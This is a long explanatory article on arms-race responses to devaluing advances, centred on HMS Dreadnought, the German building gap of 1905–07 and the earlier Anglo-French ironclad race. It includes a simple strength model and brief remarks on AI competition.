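# How rivals respond when a new weapon or AI system makes existing stockpiles obsolete

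## What it means for an advance to make a stockpile obsolete

An arms race normally adds to what each side already owns. Occasionally, one competitor introduces something so much better that everything it and its rivals have already built loses much of its value. The best-known case is HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that entered service with the Royal Navy in December 1906. She carried ten heavy guns of one calibre, compared with four on an ordinary battleship, and was about three knots faster. Britain had the world's largest battle fleet, so it had the most old ships to devalue, and it led by only one ship in the new type. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, contemporaries and historians have criticised Admiral Sir John Fisher, then head of the navy, for restarting the race on nearly equal terms. His motives are still disputed.

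Britain's rivals also faced an awkward choice. A navy with half-finished battleships of the older type could complete them, wait for a new design, spend the money on something else, or try to outbuild Britain now that every navy had few or no ships of the new type.

### Stockpiles, build rates and lags

A competitor's *stockpile* is the capability it has already built, whether ships, warheads, computer chips or trained AI models. Its *build rate* is the new capability it adds in a year. A *devaluing advance* sharply lowers the worth of existing stockpiles, including that of the competitor that makes the advance. The battleship Dreadnought was a devaluing advance because no yard could cheaply turn a *pre-dreadnought*, the older type with guns of mixed calibres, into a *dreadnought*, which had a main battery of many heavy guns of one calibre. A better shell that a navy can issue to its existing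 ships does not qualify, since those ships gain from it.

Estimates of how much value old battleships lost when Dreadnought appeared vary widely. The strongest claim, from the Churchill Archives Centre, is that she effectively made every other battleship obsolete, which would put an old ship's value near zero. Dreadnought could fire eight heavy guns to one side and her predecessors four, so by that measure an old ship was worth half a new one. History of War's *British Battleship Classes of the First World War* credits her with the firepower of two and a half pre-dreadnoughts, which makes an old ship worth 0.4 of a new one. In war games begun in 1903, the US Naval War College rated a ship with twelve heavy guns as equal to three or more of the conventional type. An old ship's value also depended on the enemy, since a pre-dreadnought was as useful in 1907 as in 1905 against a navy with no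 dreadnoughts.

Ships still under construction also lost value. History of War describes the two British ships of the Lord Nelson class as obsolescent before they were complete. In July 1906, Britain, France and Germany each had six battleships under construction and the United States had twelve, according to the official count in *Naval Construction* in Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. The count does not separate old designs from new ones.

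The *response lag* is the time from a leader's advance to a rival's equivalent, and a figure for it means little unless it specifies which two events it measures between. Britain laid Dreadnought's keel in October 1905, and the United States laid the keels of its first ships with a uniform heavy battery, South Carolina and Michigan, in December 1906, a lag of fourteen months. Measured between completions, the lag was more than three years, because the American ships were not ready until early 1910. Congress had authorised them in March 1905, before work on Dreadnought's hull began, so by date of authorisation there was no lag and arguably no response.

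### The possible responses

| Response | What the rival does | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign gap | Starts nothing new for a time, because the old design is no longer worth building and the new one, or its facilities, is not ready | Design papers and dock works in progress; money still in the budget |
| Voluntary pause | Halts although it could have gone on building | A usable design, free capacity and a decision to stop |
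| Negotiated pause | Halts or limits building by agreement with rivals | A treaty or exchange of promises, with limits on more than one side |
| Acceleration | Builds faster than it had planned before the advance | Orders and budgets above the earlier plan |
| Resumption | Returns to building after a gap or pause, at the old rate or a higher one | The first new construction start after the break |
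| Asymmetric response | Answers with a different and usually cheaper kind of capability | Money moving to another class of weapon |
| Preventive attack | Strikes before the balance shifts further | War plans and minutes of meetings, or the attack itself |

A rival can do several of these in turn, or two at once. For example, a navy that stops laying down battleships while it orders submarines is in a redesign gap and may also be making an asymmetric response, which would be visible only in its submarine budget.

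A redesign gap and a voluntary pause both appear as a run of zeros in a list of construction starts, but design papers can distinguish them. The navy had little construction to pause if its architects were still arguing over gun layouts or the docks were too narrow for the new hull. If the design was finished and a yard was free to build it, someone chose to wait. Construction can also stop for reasons that fit neither term, such as a strike, an empty treasury, or a foreign supplier's failure to deliver the guns.

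Resumption can also be mistaken for acceleration. A navy might plan to start two ships a year, start none in the first year after an advance, and then start four in the second. The second year's figure is double the plan, but the two-year total is the four ships originally planned, so the navy has caught up rather than accelerated. Only comparing the running total with the old plan shows the difference.

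Completions are poorer evidence than starts because a battleship often took about three years to build. Several of the ships that joined the fleet just after 1906 were already under construction before anyone outside Britain had seen Dreadnought, and a break in starts would show up in completions late and less clearly. Hansard's *Battleships British and German* gives 27 British and 14 German battleships completed in 1899–1905, then 18 and 14 from 1906 to July 1912, so Germany completed about two a year both before and after the change of type. The count leaves out the dreadnought cruisers (fast ships with the new heavy armament and thinner armour), of which Britain had completed five and Germany three.

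### What the rival would have done anyway

Each of these labels depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the advance. A year without new ships is a gap only if the rival would otherwise have built some. That can't be observed, so the best substitute is a plan the rival adopted before it knew of the advance, and there is a good one for Germany. In March 1905, seven months before work on Dreadnought's hull began, Ernest Pretyman, the Secretary to the Admiralty, told Parliament that Germany had laid down ten battleships in 1900–04. He said it had sanctioned two more for each year from 1905 to 1909, and then one in most years up to 1917 (Hansard 1905).

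If Germany had started two ships a year after 1905, that would have been no change in numbers, whatever the design. Fewer starts would suggest a gap or pause, and more would suggest an acceleration. A drop to one ship in 1910 would not have been a sign of exhaustion, because the old plan already called for it.

Legislatures amend plans for reasons unrelated to a foreign ship, and a well-informed rival may have adjusted its plan before the ship was publicly unveiled. More broadly, different causes can produce the same pattern in the data, which economists call the identification problem. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, a review of a classic mathematical account of arms races, Smith (2020) points out that two countries whose arsenals grow together may be reacting to each other, to pressures at home such as a military-industrial lobby, or to a third country. Britain had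 reason to watch third countries in 1905, because its rule was to keep a fleet as large as the next two combined, which tied its building to France and Russia as well as Germany. In May of that year, Russia lost most of its battle fleet to Japan at Tsushima, so a British cut in 1906 could owe as much to that defeat as to anything Germany did.

Statistical methods have not solved this problem. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) concludes that the strength of each side's reaction to the other is unlikely to stay constant over time. It adds that researchers have concentrated on races in which both sides accumulate the same thing, because those are easier to estimate, and that this emphasis may mislead. An advance that devalues a stockpile is a change in quality, so the well-studied cases mostly don't cover it. Dated documents from inside the rival's government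 are more useful here than a long series of spending figures.

### Relative strength after the advance

Some simple algebra shows what a leader gains and loses. Call the leader A and the rival B, and measure everything in units of the new type. A has a stockpile of S_A old units and B has S_B. After the advance each old unit is worth d of a new one, with d between 0 and 1. A adds b_A new units a year from the start, so after t years its strength is d·S_A + b_A·t. B adds nothing until its response lag of L years has run out and b_B a year from then on, which gives it d·S_B + b_B·(t − L). The relative strength of A to B, for t at or after L, is the first divided by the second:

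R(t) = (d·S_A + b_A·t) / (d·S_B + b_B·(t − L))

Before L, the denominator is d·S_B. The ratio does not change at the moment of the advance, because d multiplies both stockpiles and cancels out, so any change depends on what happens afterward.

In an invented case, A has 40 units and builds 4 a year, while B has 20 and builds 3 a year. An old unit keeps a quarter of its value after the advance (d = 0.25), and B needs a year and a half to respond.

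| Years after the advance | Advance, rival lags 1.5 years | No advance | Advance, rival does not lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.20 | 1.88 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 25 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.38 |

A's advantage climbs from 2.0 to 3.2 while B has nothing new to launch, then drops to 1.94 by year 5, still above the 1.71 it would have been without the advance. After year 15, A is slightly worse off than it would have been without the advance. If B can copy the advance immediately, A is worse off from the first day.

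The reason is that A builds only four units for every three that B builds, so its two-to-one lead would have shrunk towards 1.33 even without the advance. The old stockpile was slowing that decline. The advance removes three quarters of this protection but gives A a head start of L years. Setting the two paths equal shows that A's lead stays permanently larger than it would have been without the advance if L is at least (1 − d)·(S_A/b_A − S_B/b_B), where S/b is the number of years it would take to build a stockpile at the current rate. In the example, A's stockpile would take 10 years to build and B's 6.7, so the threshold is 2.5 years.

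A leader that relies on past building therefore has the most to lose, as Britain did. Pretyman confirmed in Hansard (1904) that Britain had laid down 50 battleships since 1889 and Germany 27. At their 1900–04 rates of 2.6 and 2 a year, Britain would need about 19 years to build its total and Germany 13.5. With d at 0.4, the threshold is nearly three and a half years. This estimate is rough because ships laid down since 1889 only approximate the stockpile, but it suggests that the critics of 1906 had a case.

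Their case assumes, though, that no other navy would have built such a ship if Britain had not built Dreadnought. If another navy was about to build one, the leader should compare going first with going second. In the invented example, if B moves first and A follows a year and a half later, A's advantage has fallen from 2.0 to 1.05 by the time it follows, and recovers only to 1.2 by year 5. According to 1914-1918-online, the Admiralty learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans for all-big-gun ships and designed Dreadnought to pre-empt them.

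The formula also assumes that B builds nothing during its lag, but B could keep building old units. In that year and a half it would have added 4.5 of them, worth 1.1 new ones, and A's peak advantage would have been 2.6 instead of 3.2. But if B can carry the money over, and a new unit costs about as much as an old one, the same sum later buys 4.5 new units, which is the economic reason for a redesign gap. This reasoning fails where budgets lapse at the end of the year or the yards lack the capacity to catch up.

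The same arithmetic shows when each side would be tempted to attack preventively. The leader is relatively strongest just before the rival fields its first equivalent unit, while a rival that intends to fight at all would do better to fight before the leader builds up its new units.

The model counts units and ignores how well crews shoot and where the ships are. According to Hansard (1904), five of the British battleships in commission in May 1904 were outside European waters, compared with one French battleship and no German ones. The model also ignores cost. The official figures for battleships completed in the six years to March 1906, again in Hansard, work out at about £73 a ton for Britain and £92 for Germany, so equal budgets would not have bought equal fleets. The model includes only one advance, although newer battleships outclassed Dreadnought within five years. And it holds both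 build rates fixed, although acceleration, pauses and gaps are all changes in the build rate.

For AI, it is hard even to decide what S should measure. James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, objects to the phrase "AI arms race" partly because earlier races had battleships, missiles or bombs to count, and AI has no measure as simple. He also argues that AI is a software tool, mostly the product of commercial competition, and not a weapon. The first objection is serious, but the second matters less here because firms can also find that a rival has devalued what they own. L is just as uncertain. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts the view that rivals will erode an early lead in advanced AI by investing and imitating with the view that such a lead could become permanent. A single value of d doesn't fit either, because a new training method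 may make last year's models nearly worthless but leave the chips that trained them as useful as before.

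## Britain stops following new ship types and introduces one, 1858–1906

A French ship reduced the military value of Britain's battle fleet almost half a century before Fisher's Dreadnought. In the spring of 1858, a yard at Toulon began building Gloire, a steam warship with iron plates over a wooden hull. It was the first ocean-going *ironclad*, as people then called armoured ships. Britain responded with HMS Warrior, which had both an iron hull and iron armour and was about twice Gloire's size.

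Wooden line-of-battle ships lost their value. They carried some 80 to 130 guns on two or three decks and had little protection against explosive or incendiary shells. One member of Parliament described in Hansard a firing trial in which an old brig was on fire by the twelfth round. A contemporary report in pdavis.nl's *HMS Warrior (1860)* predicted that three or four shells filled with molten iron would set a wooden ship ablaze from end to end within ten minutes, but that such a shell would do no more harm on Warrior's iron decks than on a stone pavement.

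### Quick to start the new type, slow to stop the old one

Britain started its own ironclads quickly. On 25 February 1859, Sir John Pakington, the navy's political head, told the Commons that France had two armoured ships well advanced at Toulon and that Britain would build at least two (Hansard). Another member later dated the first French keel to 4 May 1858 (Hansard), so Britain announced its ships just under ten months after France began building. The Admiralty spent part of that time firing at metal plates, then had to check the results against new artillery that appeared in the autumn. It also had some experience with iron hulls. McTavish's *Building a Warrior* dates the navy's move from wood to iron to 1845–60, so Warrior came at the end of a long transition.

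Yet the speech that announced two ironclads also announced fifteen more wooden line-of-battle ships, nine of them conversions from sail to steam and six new. Pakington worried that France, which had matched Britain at 29 effective steam ships of this class in the summer of 1858, would have 40 to Britain's 36 at the end of 1859 without extra work. So Britain's first response to ironclads included speeding up work on wooden ships.

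The conversions made some sense, because the yards could convert a ship much faster than they could build one, and a wooden ship was still useful against a French fleet that was also mostly wooden. But the money bought only a temporary advantage. In May 1861, William Lindsay, an MP who opposed higher naval spending, claimed that Britain had 20 more steam line-of-battle ships than all the other European navies together. He said that the Admiralty's spokesman accepted a figure of 17. Pakington, by then in opposition, had stopped counting wooden ships and asked why France had 15 large armoured ships built or under construction when Britain had at most seven.

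It is less certain when the two navies gave up wooden line-of-battle ships. Lindsay said in 1861 that Napoleon III had decided five years earlier to build only ironclads. He isn't the best witness, since he also said an engineer he had helped send to France had found no trace of nine new ironclads there, and the Admiralty confirmed in the same debate that the French had laid them down or were about to. Britain made the change between February 1859, when Pakington was still hurrying wooden ships to completion, and May 1861, when Lord Clarence Paget, the Admiralty's spokesman, announced five more ironclads. The dockyards would build these from timber frames already cut for line-of-battle ships, lengthened to carry the weight of the armour. If Lindsay was right about 1856, Britain took three to five years to follow France in giving up wooden line-of-battle ships, though it had followed France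 into ironclads within ten months.

Paget's plan also shows that the ironclad did not devalue everything in the yards equally. A finished wooden battleship was a poor investment by 1861, but uncut or half-assembled timber could still go into an ironclad. Members of the Commons were still arguing in March 1863 over whether five proposed armoured ships should have wooden or iron hulls. Hansard records Lindsay's claim that an inch of iron plate was as strong as ten inches of oak.

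### How Britain outbuilt France

The alarm of 1861 faded within three years. These are the totals in commission according to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, a short account on a military-history website:

| Year | French ironclads in commission | British ironclads in commission |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 1 | 2 |
| 1862 | 5 | 4 |
| 1863 | 5 | 5 |
| 1864 | 5 | 11 |
| 1865 | 9 | 15 |

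The figures are approximate. StrategyPage also counts fourteen British ironclads laid down in 1859 and 1860, twice as many as Pakington could find in May 1861. But the broad pattern fits the two countries' resources. Lindsay put the French naval vote at £4.9 million and British spending at more than £12 million, and Britain could also use private shipbuilders. The royal dockyards had no room for the first ironclads, and only nine of their 42 building slips could take the largest ships, so Pakington sent the armoured ships to contractors.

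The episode became the model for how a leading navy should treat other people's inventions. Britain had the most to lose from a radical new type of ship, so it would let a rival introduce one and pay for the experiment, then use its larger yards to build more of them than the rival could. By the previous section's formula, this policy works if the leader's response lag is short and its build rate is high. However, the leader is vulnerable while it catches up. Gloire entered service in August 1860, according to Wikipedia's *French ironclad Gloire*, and Britain had no clear lead in ironclads until 1864, so for about four years it depended on France not wanting a war.

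### A halted ship in 1871

Construction sometimes stopped for reasons unrelated to a rival. In September 1870, Pembroke Dockyard laid the keel of an ironclad called Fury. That same month the turret ship Captain capsized in a storm, and in January 1871 the Admiralty set up a committee to review the stability of its designs. The Admiralty stopped work on Fury, whose frames were already up and partly plated. The designers widened the hull by 18 inches, extended the raised armoured structure across its full width and thickened the heaviest armour from 12 to 14 inches. They also took the chance to fit more economical engines and larger guns. The navy renamed the ship Dreadnought, launched her in March 1875 and completed her in February 1879.

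This was a small redesign gap that interrupted one ship rather than a whole building programme. The yard had the slip, the workers and a half-built hull, but no design that the Admiralty trusted. There was little hurry, since the finished ship went straight into reserve for five years. She took almost eight and a half years from keel to completion, compared with fourteen months for her more famous namesake.

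### Why the 1906 ship had only heavy guns

A typical battleship of the 1890s had four 12-inch guns, which were slow to load, and a larger number of medium guns, usually 6-inch, which did most of the damage at short range. In 1903, the US Navy ordered a torpedo that could run 4,000 yards, and by 1904 its war college was studying ranges of 7,000 to 8,000 yards. A captain who wanted to stay clear of torpedoes therefore had to fight at distances where 6-inch guns were inaccurate. Their high rate of fire also mattered less at long range, because gunners had to see where one shell fell before correcting the next.

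Heavy guns had meanwhile come to fire much faster. A 12-inch gun fired about one round every four minutes in 1895 and two a minute by 1902. At the Battle of the Yellow Sea in August 1904, Russian and Japanese battleships hit each other with 12-inch shells at about 14,000 yards, more than three times the range at which the Japanese had opened fire against China ten years earlier.

All this was a reason to carry more heavy guns. Making them all the same calibre had more practical reasons, since one set of range calculations would do for the whole battery and the ship needed only one kind of heavy ammunition. Confusion between the splashes of 12-inch shells and slightly smaller ones was probably not a reason, though it is a popular explanation. The firing methods of 1905 were not advanced enough for the confusion to matter much, and the designers do not seem to have worried about it.

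For years Fisher had preferred 9.2-inch or 10-inch guns because they fired faster, according to a 2024 article by the historian Matthew Wright for Navy General Board, a naval-history website. But the committee that Fisher set up to settle the design wanted 12-inch guns, and he agreed.

The committee took a larger technical risk with the engines. Piston engines risked breaking down if they ran at full speed for long, according to 1914-1918-online. Steam turbines could sustain full speed and would save about 1,100 tons, but the Royal Navy had tried them only in small warships. The committee chose turbines in January 1905, and the ship made 21.6 knots on trial in October 1906. Because so much of the design was untested, the Admiralty decided to order no more battleships until it had the results.

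### Fourteen months, with other ships' guns

Portsmouth Dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel on 2 October 1905, launched the hull on 10 February 1906 and had the ship in commission on 2 December. This took 14 months, while a large British warship usually took two years. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online dates the keel to February 1906, the month of the launch, which understates the building time by four months.

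Dreadnought's builders saved some time by simplifying the internal structure and using a few standard sizes of plate. They also saved time by taking guns and turrets that manufacturers had already completed for other ships. Sir William White, a former head of naval design, attacked this practice in April 1906. According to Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, White charged that the Admiralty was using parts that Parliament had paid for under earlier budgets. He thought that this disrupted work elsewhere and made the official cost of £1.68 million far too low, and that no yard could repeat the schedule. White was an opponent of Fisher's, but his claim about the schedule held up well. The first of the big-gun cruisers from the same year's programme was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908, two years after Dreadnought.

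Which navy finished first also depended on the supply of heavy guns. Japan laid the keel of the battleship Satsuma in May 1905, five months before Dreadnought's, and planned to arm the ship with twelve 12-inch guns. But Japan had to import those guns from Britain and could not get enough, so it completed the ship with four and filled the other positions with 10-inch guns. American designers finished detailed plans for all-big-gun ships in November 1905, but the first keel was not laid until over a year later. At least three navies therefore had the idea by 1905. Britain got such a ship to sea first mainly because it had spare guns and turrets, an experienced yard and a chief who wanted the ship quickly.

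Secrecy probably did little to delay rivals. Fisher withheld more of the official details of the new ships than was usual, but White objected that professionals abroad could learn what they needed anyway. If White was right, rivals took months or years to respond mostly because they had to design their own ships and find guns, docks and money.

### What Fisher was trying to do

The budget that paid for Dreadnought is a useful check on historians' explanations of why Britain, the naval power with the most to lose, abandoned a policy that had served it so well. The 1905–06 estimates provided for one battleship and four armoured cruisers. The Admiralty later dropped one of the cruisers, and the other three became the Invincible class, the first of the fast, thinly armoured dreadnought cruisers that the navy later called battle cruisers.

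Before Fisher took over in October 1904, Lord Selborne, then the navy's political head, planned at most five battleships and eight armoured cruisers over two years, according to Wright's Navy General Board article. That averages two and a half battleships and four cruisers a year, so Fisher's first programme cut the number of battleships without raising the number of cruisers. Over the two years Britain ordered seven large ships, after critics in Parliament had helped remove one more in 1906, compared with Selborne's maximum of thirteen. Selborne also wanted reductions, so Fisher was not solely responsible for them, but the smaller programme makes it unlikely that the navy was set on a battleship race.

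This fits poorly with the traditional account, which Arthur Marder set out in a five-volume history published between 1961 and 1970. Marder held that the Admiralty had already identified Germany as the main threat, and that Dreadnought was the centrepiece of Fisher's response. But Germany was building battleships, and a programme with only one battleship among its five large ships was a weak response. Ross similarly complains that Marder's account is all about Dreadnought, although cruisers made up most of the programme.

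A group of later historians put the cruisers first. As Ross summarises their work, Jon Sumida (1989) argued that Britain was running out of money for the number and variety of ships it thought it needed, so it had to look for cheaper ways to do the same jobs. Charles Fairbanks (1991) pointed to the savings from using fewer types of gun and to the threat from French cruisers, which could attack British merchant ships worldwide. Nicholas Lambert (1999) found a complete alternative strategy in Fisher's papers. Submarines and torpedo craft would make the seas around Britain too dangerous for an invasion fleet, and squadrons of fast, heavily armed cruisers would protect the empire and its trade. Together they would do most of what battleships did for less money.

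The 1905–06 estimates fit this reading well, and the comparison with Selborne's plan fits Sumida's part of it best, but the following year's estimates do not fit. In January 1906 a committee of officers Fisher had picked himself recommended that all of the next large ships be battleships of the Dreadnought type. The strategy also relied on hitting targets at very long range, and the calculating device Fisher was counting on for this was still in development. He may have wanted to replace the battleship, but over the two years he managed to order four battleships and three cruisers.

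Ross (2010) tries to explain why Fisher, with those views, built a battleship at all. He thinks Dreadnought was a technology demonstrator, a single ship meant to prove turbines and a uniform battery to people who measured naval power in battleships. Fisher could also hurry the work more easily at Portsmouth, a yard he had once run, than at the private firm that had developed the cruiser's design. This theory would explain why only one battleship was ordered. But the same budget included the cruisers, which had the same kind of engines and guns, so the doubters Dreadnought was supposed to persuade had already agreed to pay for four more ships before her keel was laid. Her trials could at most influence later programmes, and there they worked against the cruisers, because for two years she was the only finished example of the new technology.

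Ross also considers whether Fisher could have stopped building battleships until the cruisers were ready. He thinks Britain was far enough ahead to do it. But British yards could build faster and more cheaply than foreign ones only while they had regular orders, so a pause would have reduced the advantage that made it safe. A pause would also have been politically difficult, since dropping even one battleship in 1906 caused an outcry.

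Wright agrees that Dreadnought was an interim ship, but he thinks Fisher was heading for a fast battleship that would combine both types. The best evidence is a sketch dated 2 December 1905, two months after work on Dreadnought began, for a 24-knot ship with ten 12-inch guns and armour similar to Dreadnought's. Wright writes in Navy General Board that Fisher's advisers rejected the design because it needed triple gun mountings, which did not exist in Britain and would take years to develop. It was also about a quarter larger, so three would cost as much as four Dreadnoughts. Dreadnought was not yet afloat, and the advisers did not want to make it obsolete until Britain had a sufficient lead in modern ships.

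Historians such as Matthew Seligmann have since returned attention to the German threat. They object that the case for France and Russia relies too heavily on what Fisher wrote between 1899 and 1902, when he commanded the Mediterranean Fleet and it was his job to worry about those two navies. Others at the Admiralty were less impressed by them, especially the Russians, once they had accurate intelligence. The German threat does not easily explain the cruisers, because Germany had no comparable fleet of commerce raiders. This is partly because the cruisers were not only for protecting trade. They were already meant to harry an enemy battle fleet as well, and this role became official doctrine in 1905.

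Putting the decisions in date order resolves some of this disagreement. The March 1905 estimates came before Tsushima, while Russia still had a battle fleet and long-range cruisers had an obvious use. By the time Fisher's committee met in January 1906, Russia was no longer a naval threat, France was becoming a friend and Germany was the remaining rival. The committee gave this as a reason for building battleships. Finance therefore explains the programme that included Dreadnought better than the German threat does, though the German threat is a good explanation for the programme that followed.

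### Whether Britain needed to go first

In 2007 John Brooks judged the policy risky and unnecessary, whatever its motives. Britain's position in early 1905 was strong and improving, and only the United States was working towards an all-big-gun battleship, and slowly. He argued that Germany would not consider more than four 11-inch guns until it had news of Dreadnought. Britain could have gone on improving its existing type and relied on its shipyards to respond if another country built an all-big-gun battleship first, as it had after Gloire.

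The budget cannot settle this, but it exposes a weakness in the alternative. Ross points out that Brooks says little about the cruisers. Once Britain had ordered these faster ships, with eight heavy guns each, there was little point in building slower battleships with four. To keep building the old type, the Admiralty would have had to give up both new designs.

Brooks has a strong case on the dates, though. Satsuma was short of guns, the Italian navy had declined to build its own designer's proposal, and the first American ships were not ready until 1910. A British yard working at the normal pace could have started in 1907 and still finished first. The case is less certain for Germany. Wright's Navy General Board article cites research by Dirk Nottelmann indicating that the German naval office studied all-big-gun ships from 1904, in response to the mixed-calibre Lord Nelson class. If that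 is right, Britain's last mixed-calibre ships had already set off the change that Brooks thinks Britain could have postponed.

Fisher may have expected the opposite effect abroad. Ross suggests that Britain built Dreadnought so fast partly to shock rivals into hesitating over their own programmes.

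## The gap in German battleship building, 1905–1907

In an October 1907 letter to King Edward VII, published in part in *Memories* (1919), Fisher wrote that Dreadnought had "paralysed" Germany. He said that, as of that March, Germany had laid down no dreadnoughts and had not begun any battleship or big cruiser for eighteen months. The German navy had struggled with the problem all that time and done nothing. To use ships of the new size, Germany would have to widen and deepen the Kiel Canal and dredge its harbours and their approaches. This would cost £12.5 million, enough to build seven more Dreadnoughts at the ship's official price.

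This letter is the best-known evidence that rivals stop building when an advance makes their ships obsolete, and the claim became broader as people repeated it. The newspaper article *Secret History of the Dreadnought* said the ship had paralysed shipbuilding throughout the world, but the United States laid the keels of two all-big-gun battleships in the month that Dreadnought entered service.

Fisher had reasons to exaggerate. He was answering an alarmist book about German intentions by a Mr Reich, and newspapers that accused him of letting the navy grow weak. But 150 members of Parliament had just prepared a paper arguing that Britain was too strong to need any new ships. The claim that Germany was paralysed was a good reply to the newspapers but would have helped those members, and Fisher told the king that he did not want to publicise the figures. He may also have thought of the argument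 late. According to Navy General Board, a summary of his policy that he had assembled in January 1907 shows that he saw value for money as Dreadnought's main advantage.

### The keel dates

The dates on which German yards started and finished their large ships are a good test of the letter.

| Ship | Type | Keel laid | In commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | Pre-dreadnought | 20 June 1903 | 3 August 1906 |
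| Pommern | Pre-dreadnought | 22 March 1904 | 6 August 1907 |
| Hannover | Pre-dreadnought | 7 November 1904 | 1 October 1907 |
| Schlesien | Pre-dreadnought | 19 November 1904 | 5 May 1908 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Pre-dreadnought | 18 August 1905 | 6 July 1908 |
| Blücher | Armoured cruiser | 21 February 1907 | 1 October 1909 |
| Rheinland | Dreadnought | 1 June 1907 | 30 April 1910 |
| Posen | Dreadnought | 11 June 1907 | 31 May 1910 |
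| Nassau | Dreadnought | 22 July 1907 | 1 October 1909 |
| Westfalen | Dreadnought | 12 August 1907 | 16 November 1909 |

Fisher's figure of eighteen months was almost exactly right, since Germany laid down Blücher eighteen months and three days after Schleswig-Holstein. He was slightly out of date about big cruisers, because work on Blücher had begun eight days before the start of March 1907. He also understated the gap in battleships, which lasted twenty-one and a half months. He correctly doubted that Germany had begun a dreadnought by late May, though it began one a few days later.

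Germany started no more battleships of the old type during the gap, but it kept paying for those already under construction. Its yards launched four of the five Deutschland-class ships in that period and finished the last in July 1908, nineteen months after Dreadnought had made the class second-rate.

Sorting the ships by budget year also removes most of the gap. The navy had planned to start two battleships in each budget year from 1901, or fourteen over the seven budgets to 1907. Germany built fourteen: five of the Braunschweig class, the five Deutschlands and the four Nassaus. The Reichstag, the German parliament, voted money for two of the Nassaus in 1906 and two in 1907. Germany therefore funded two battleships in each of the seven years, the rate that Pretyman had told the Commons to expect.

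The delay came between the budget vote and the start of construction. The German budget year began on 1 April. If two ships are assigned to each budget year, Hannover belonged to the 1904 budget and was the slowest of the Deutschland class to start, about seven months into the year. Schleswig-Holstein, from the 1905 budget, started after four and a half months. Nassau and Westfalen, the two ships of the 1906 budget, started after about sixteen months. Rheinland and Posen, from the 1907 budget, started after little more than two months, before the 1906 ships. The German paralysis that Fisher described was therefore a delay of between nine months and a year in starting two battleships.

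### Three years of designs

German designers began work on a successor to the Deutschlands in 1903, and the navy meant to start building it in 1906. At first they planned another mixed-calibre ship. In December 1903 Emperor Wilhelm II asked for one of about 13,300 tonnes, with four 28 cm (11-inch) guns and eight of 21 cm. The resulting designs improved too little on the Deutschlands to be worth building. In February 1904 he asked for a slightly larger ship with ten medium guns, then interrupted that work to ask for a much faster ship with smaller main guns.

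By April 1904 the navy had rejected all of these. The Imperial Naval Office, the ministry run by Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, then drew up three projects of its own. Each kept four 28 cm guns and added a medium battery of twelve 21 cm guns, sixteen 21 cm guns or eight 24 cm guns. The office preferred the ship with twelve medium guns. It was cheaper than the one with sixteen, which would also have needed a wider Kiel Canal.

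Wilhelm approved a developed version of the design on 7 January 1905, but it was out of date almost at once. The navy learned that Britain's Lord Nelson class would have ten 9.2-inch guns in addition to its main battery, and estimated that the next British class would be even more powerful. The designers started again. Their new sketches included the first German all-big-gun battleships, with eight 28 cm guns, four in twin turrets and four in single turrets. Wilhelm approved this type on 18 March 1905, six and a half months before Portsmouth Dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel.

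He then read about fast Italian battleships and pressed for something similar. Tirpitz refused, partly because the naval law of 1900 treated battleships and large cruisers as separate categories, and partly because his Construction Department had no time for another project. It was also working on the cruiser that became Blücher, which went through more than twenty numbered designs.

The battleship kept growing in successive designs. In September 1905, design F replaced the four single turrets with twin turrets, bringing the total to twelve heavy guns. On 4 October, Wilhelm approved design G, which had better protection against torpedoes and mines. G2 rearranged the magazines and boiler rooms, and G3 had a different turret layout that proved unworkable. G7b was approved on 3 March 1906, and G7d, which had two funnels instead of three and a new bow, was approved on 14 April. The order to build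 the first ship followed on 31 May.

This sequence is hard to reconcile with Brooks's view that Germany would not consider more than four 11-inch guns until it had news of Dreadnought, because the emperor approved a design with eight in March 1905. Both accounts can be right only if "news of Dreadnought" includes the German navy's estimates from January, when Fisher's committee was still at work. Those estimates were guesses about the ship that became Dreadnought, while the navy's firm information concerned the Lord Nelsons. Nottelmann's research puts German interest in all-big-gun ships even earlier, in 1904, although in this sequence the first drawings of them date from early 1905.

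Brooks may still be partly right about the size of the German ships. The increase from eight heavy guns to twelve came between March and October 1905, when more reliable reports of Dreadnought could have reached Berlin. But by Dreadnought's launch at Portsmouth in February 1906, Germany had already settled on twelve guns. The later changes were minor, so the finished ship hardly affected the German design, even if it shocked the designers.

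### Why the first two ships waited

The redesign explains why Germany laid down no battleships in late 1905 and early 1906, but it doesn't fully explain the delay over the following year. The design was ready by mid-April 1906, the money came in May, and the navy had always intended to start in 1906. Yet it didn't lay down a battleship until June 1907.

Blücher was laid down nine months after the Reichstag funded her, about five months sooner than the first two Nassaus, which were funded on the same day. Her design was also new, but it developed an existing type and kept the 21 cm calibre of earlier German cruisers. The five-month difference is a very rough measure, based on only one cruiser, of how much the change of type delayed the Nassaus after the money was available.

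Delays with guns and turrets probably account for some of the gap. The Nassaus needed a new 28 cm gun and a new turret, which German designers were still working on in 1907. That would also explain why all four keels were laid within eleven weeks although the ships were funded in two budgets. The same problem had delayed Japan's Satsuma, while Britain had avoided it by taking guns and turrets from other ships.

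A shortage of building slips is less likely to explain the gap. The Wilhelmshaven dockyard launched Hannover in September 1905 and the Vulcan yard at Stettin launched Pommern that December, and each then went at least eighteen months before starting its next battleship. However, the Nassaus were over 18 metres longer and almost 5 metres wider than the Deutschlands, so the yards may have had to enlarge their slips first.

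### The canal held Germany to the old type

The Kiel Canal, completed in 1895, allowed German warships to move between the Baltic and the North Sea without going around Denmark. Fisher was right that bigger ships would require expensive work on the canal, but he was wrong about when this would matter.

The canal had affected German designs for years before Britain laid down Dreadnought. Even as the navy was building the Deutschlands, critics in Germany complained that the ships were outdated. Tirpitz insisted on them because they were the largest ships that would fit the existing canal and harbours, and because he did not want another fight with the Reichstag over money so soon after the law of 1900. The canal therefore kept Germany building pre-dreadnoughts for longer than it otherwise might have, rather than causing a pause in construction.

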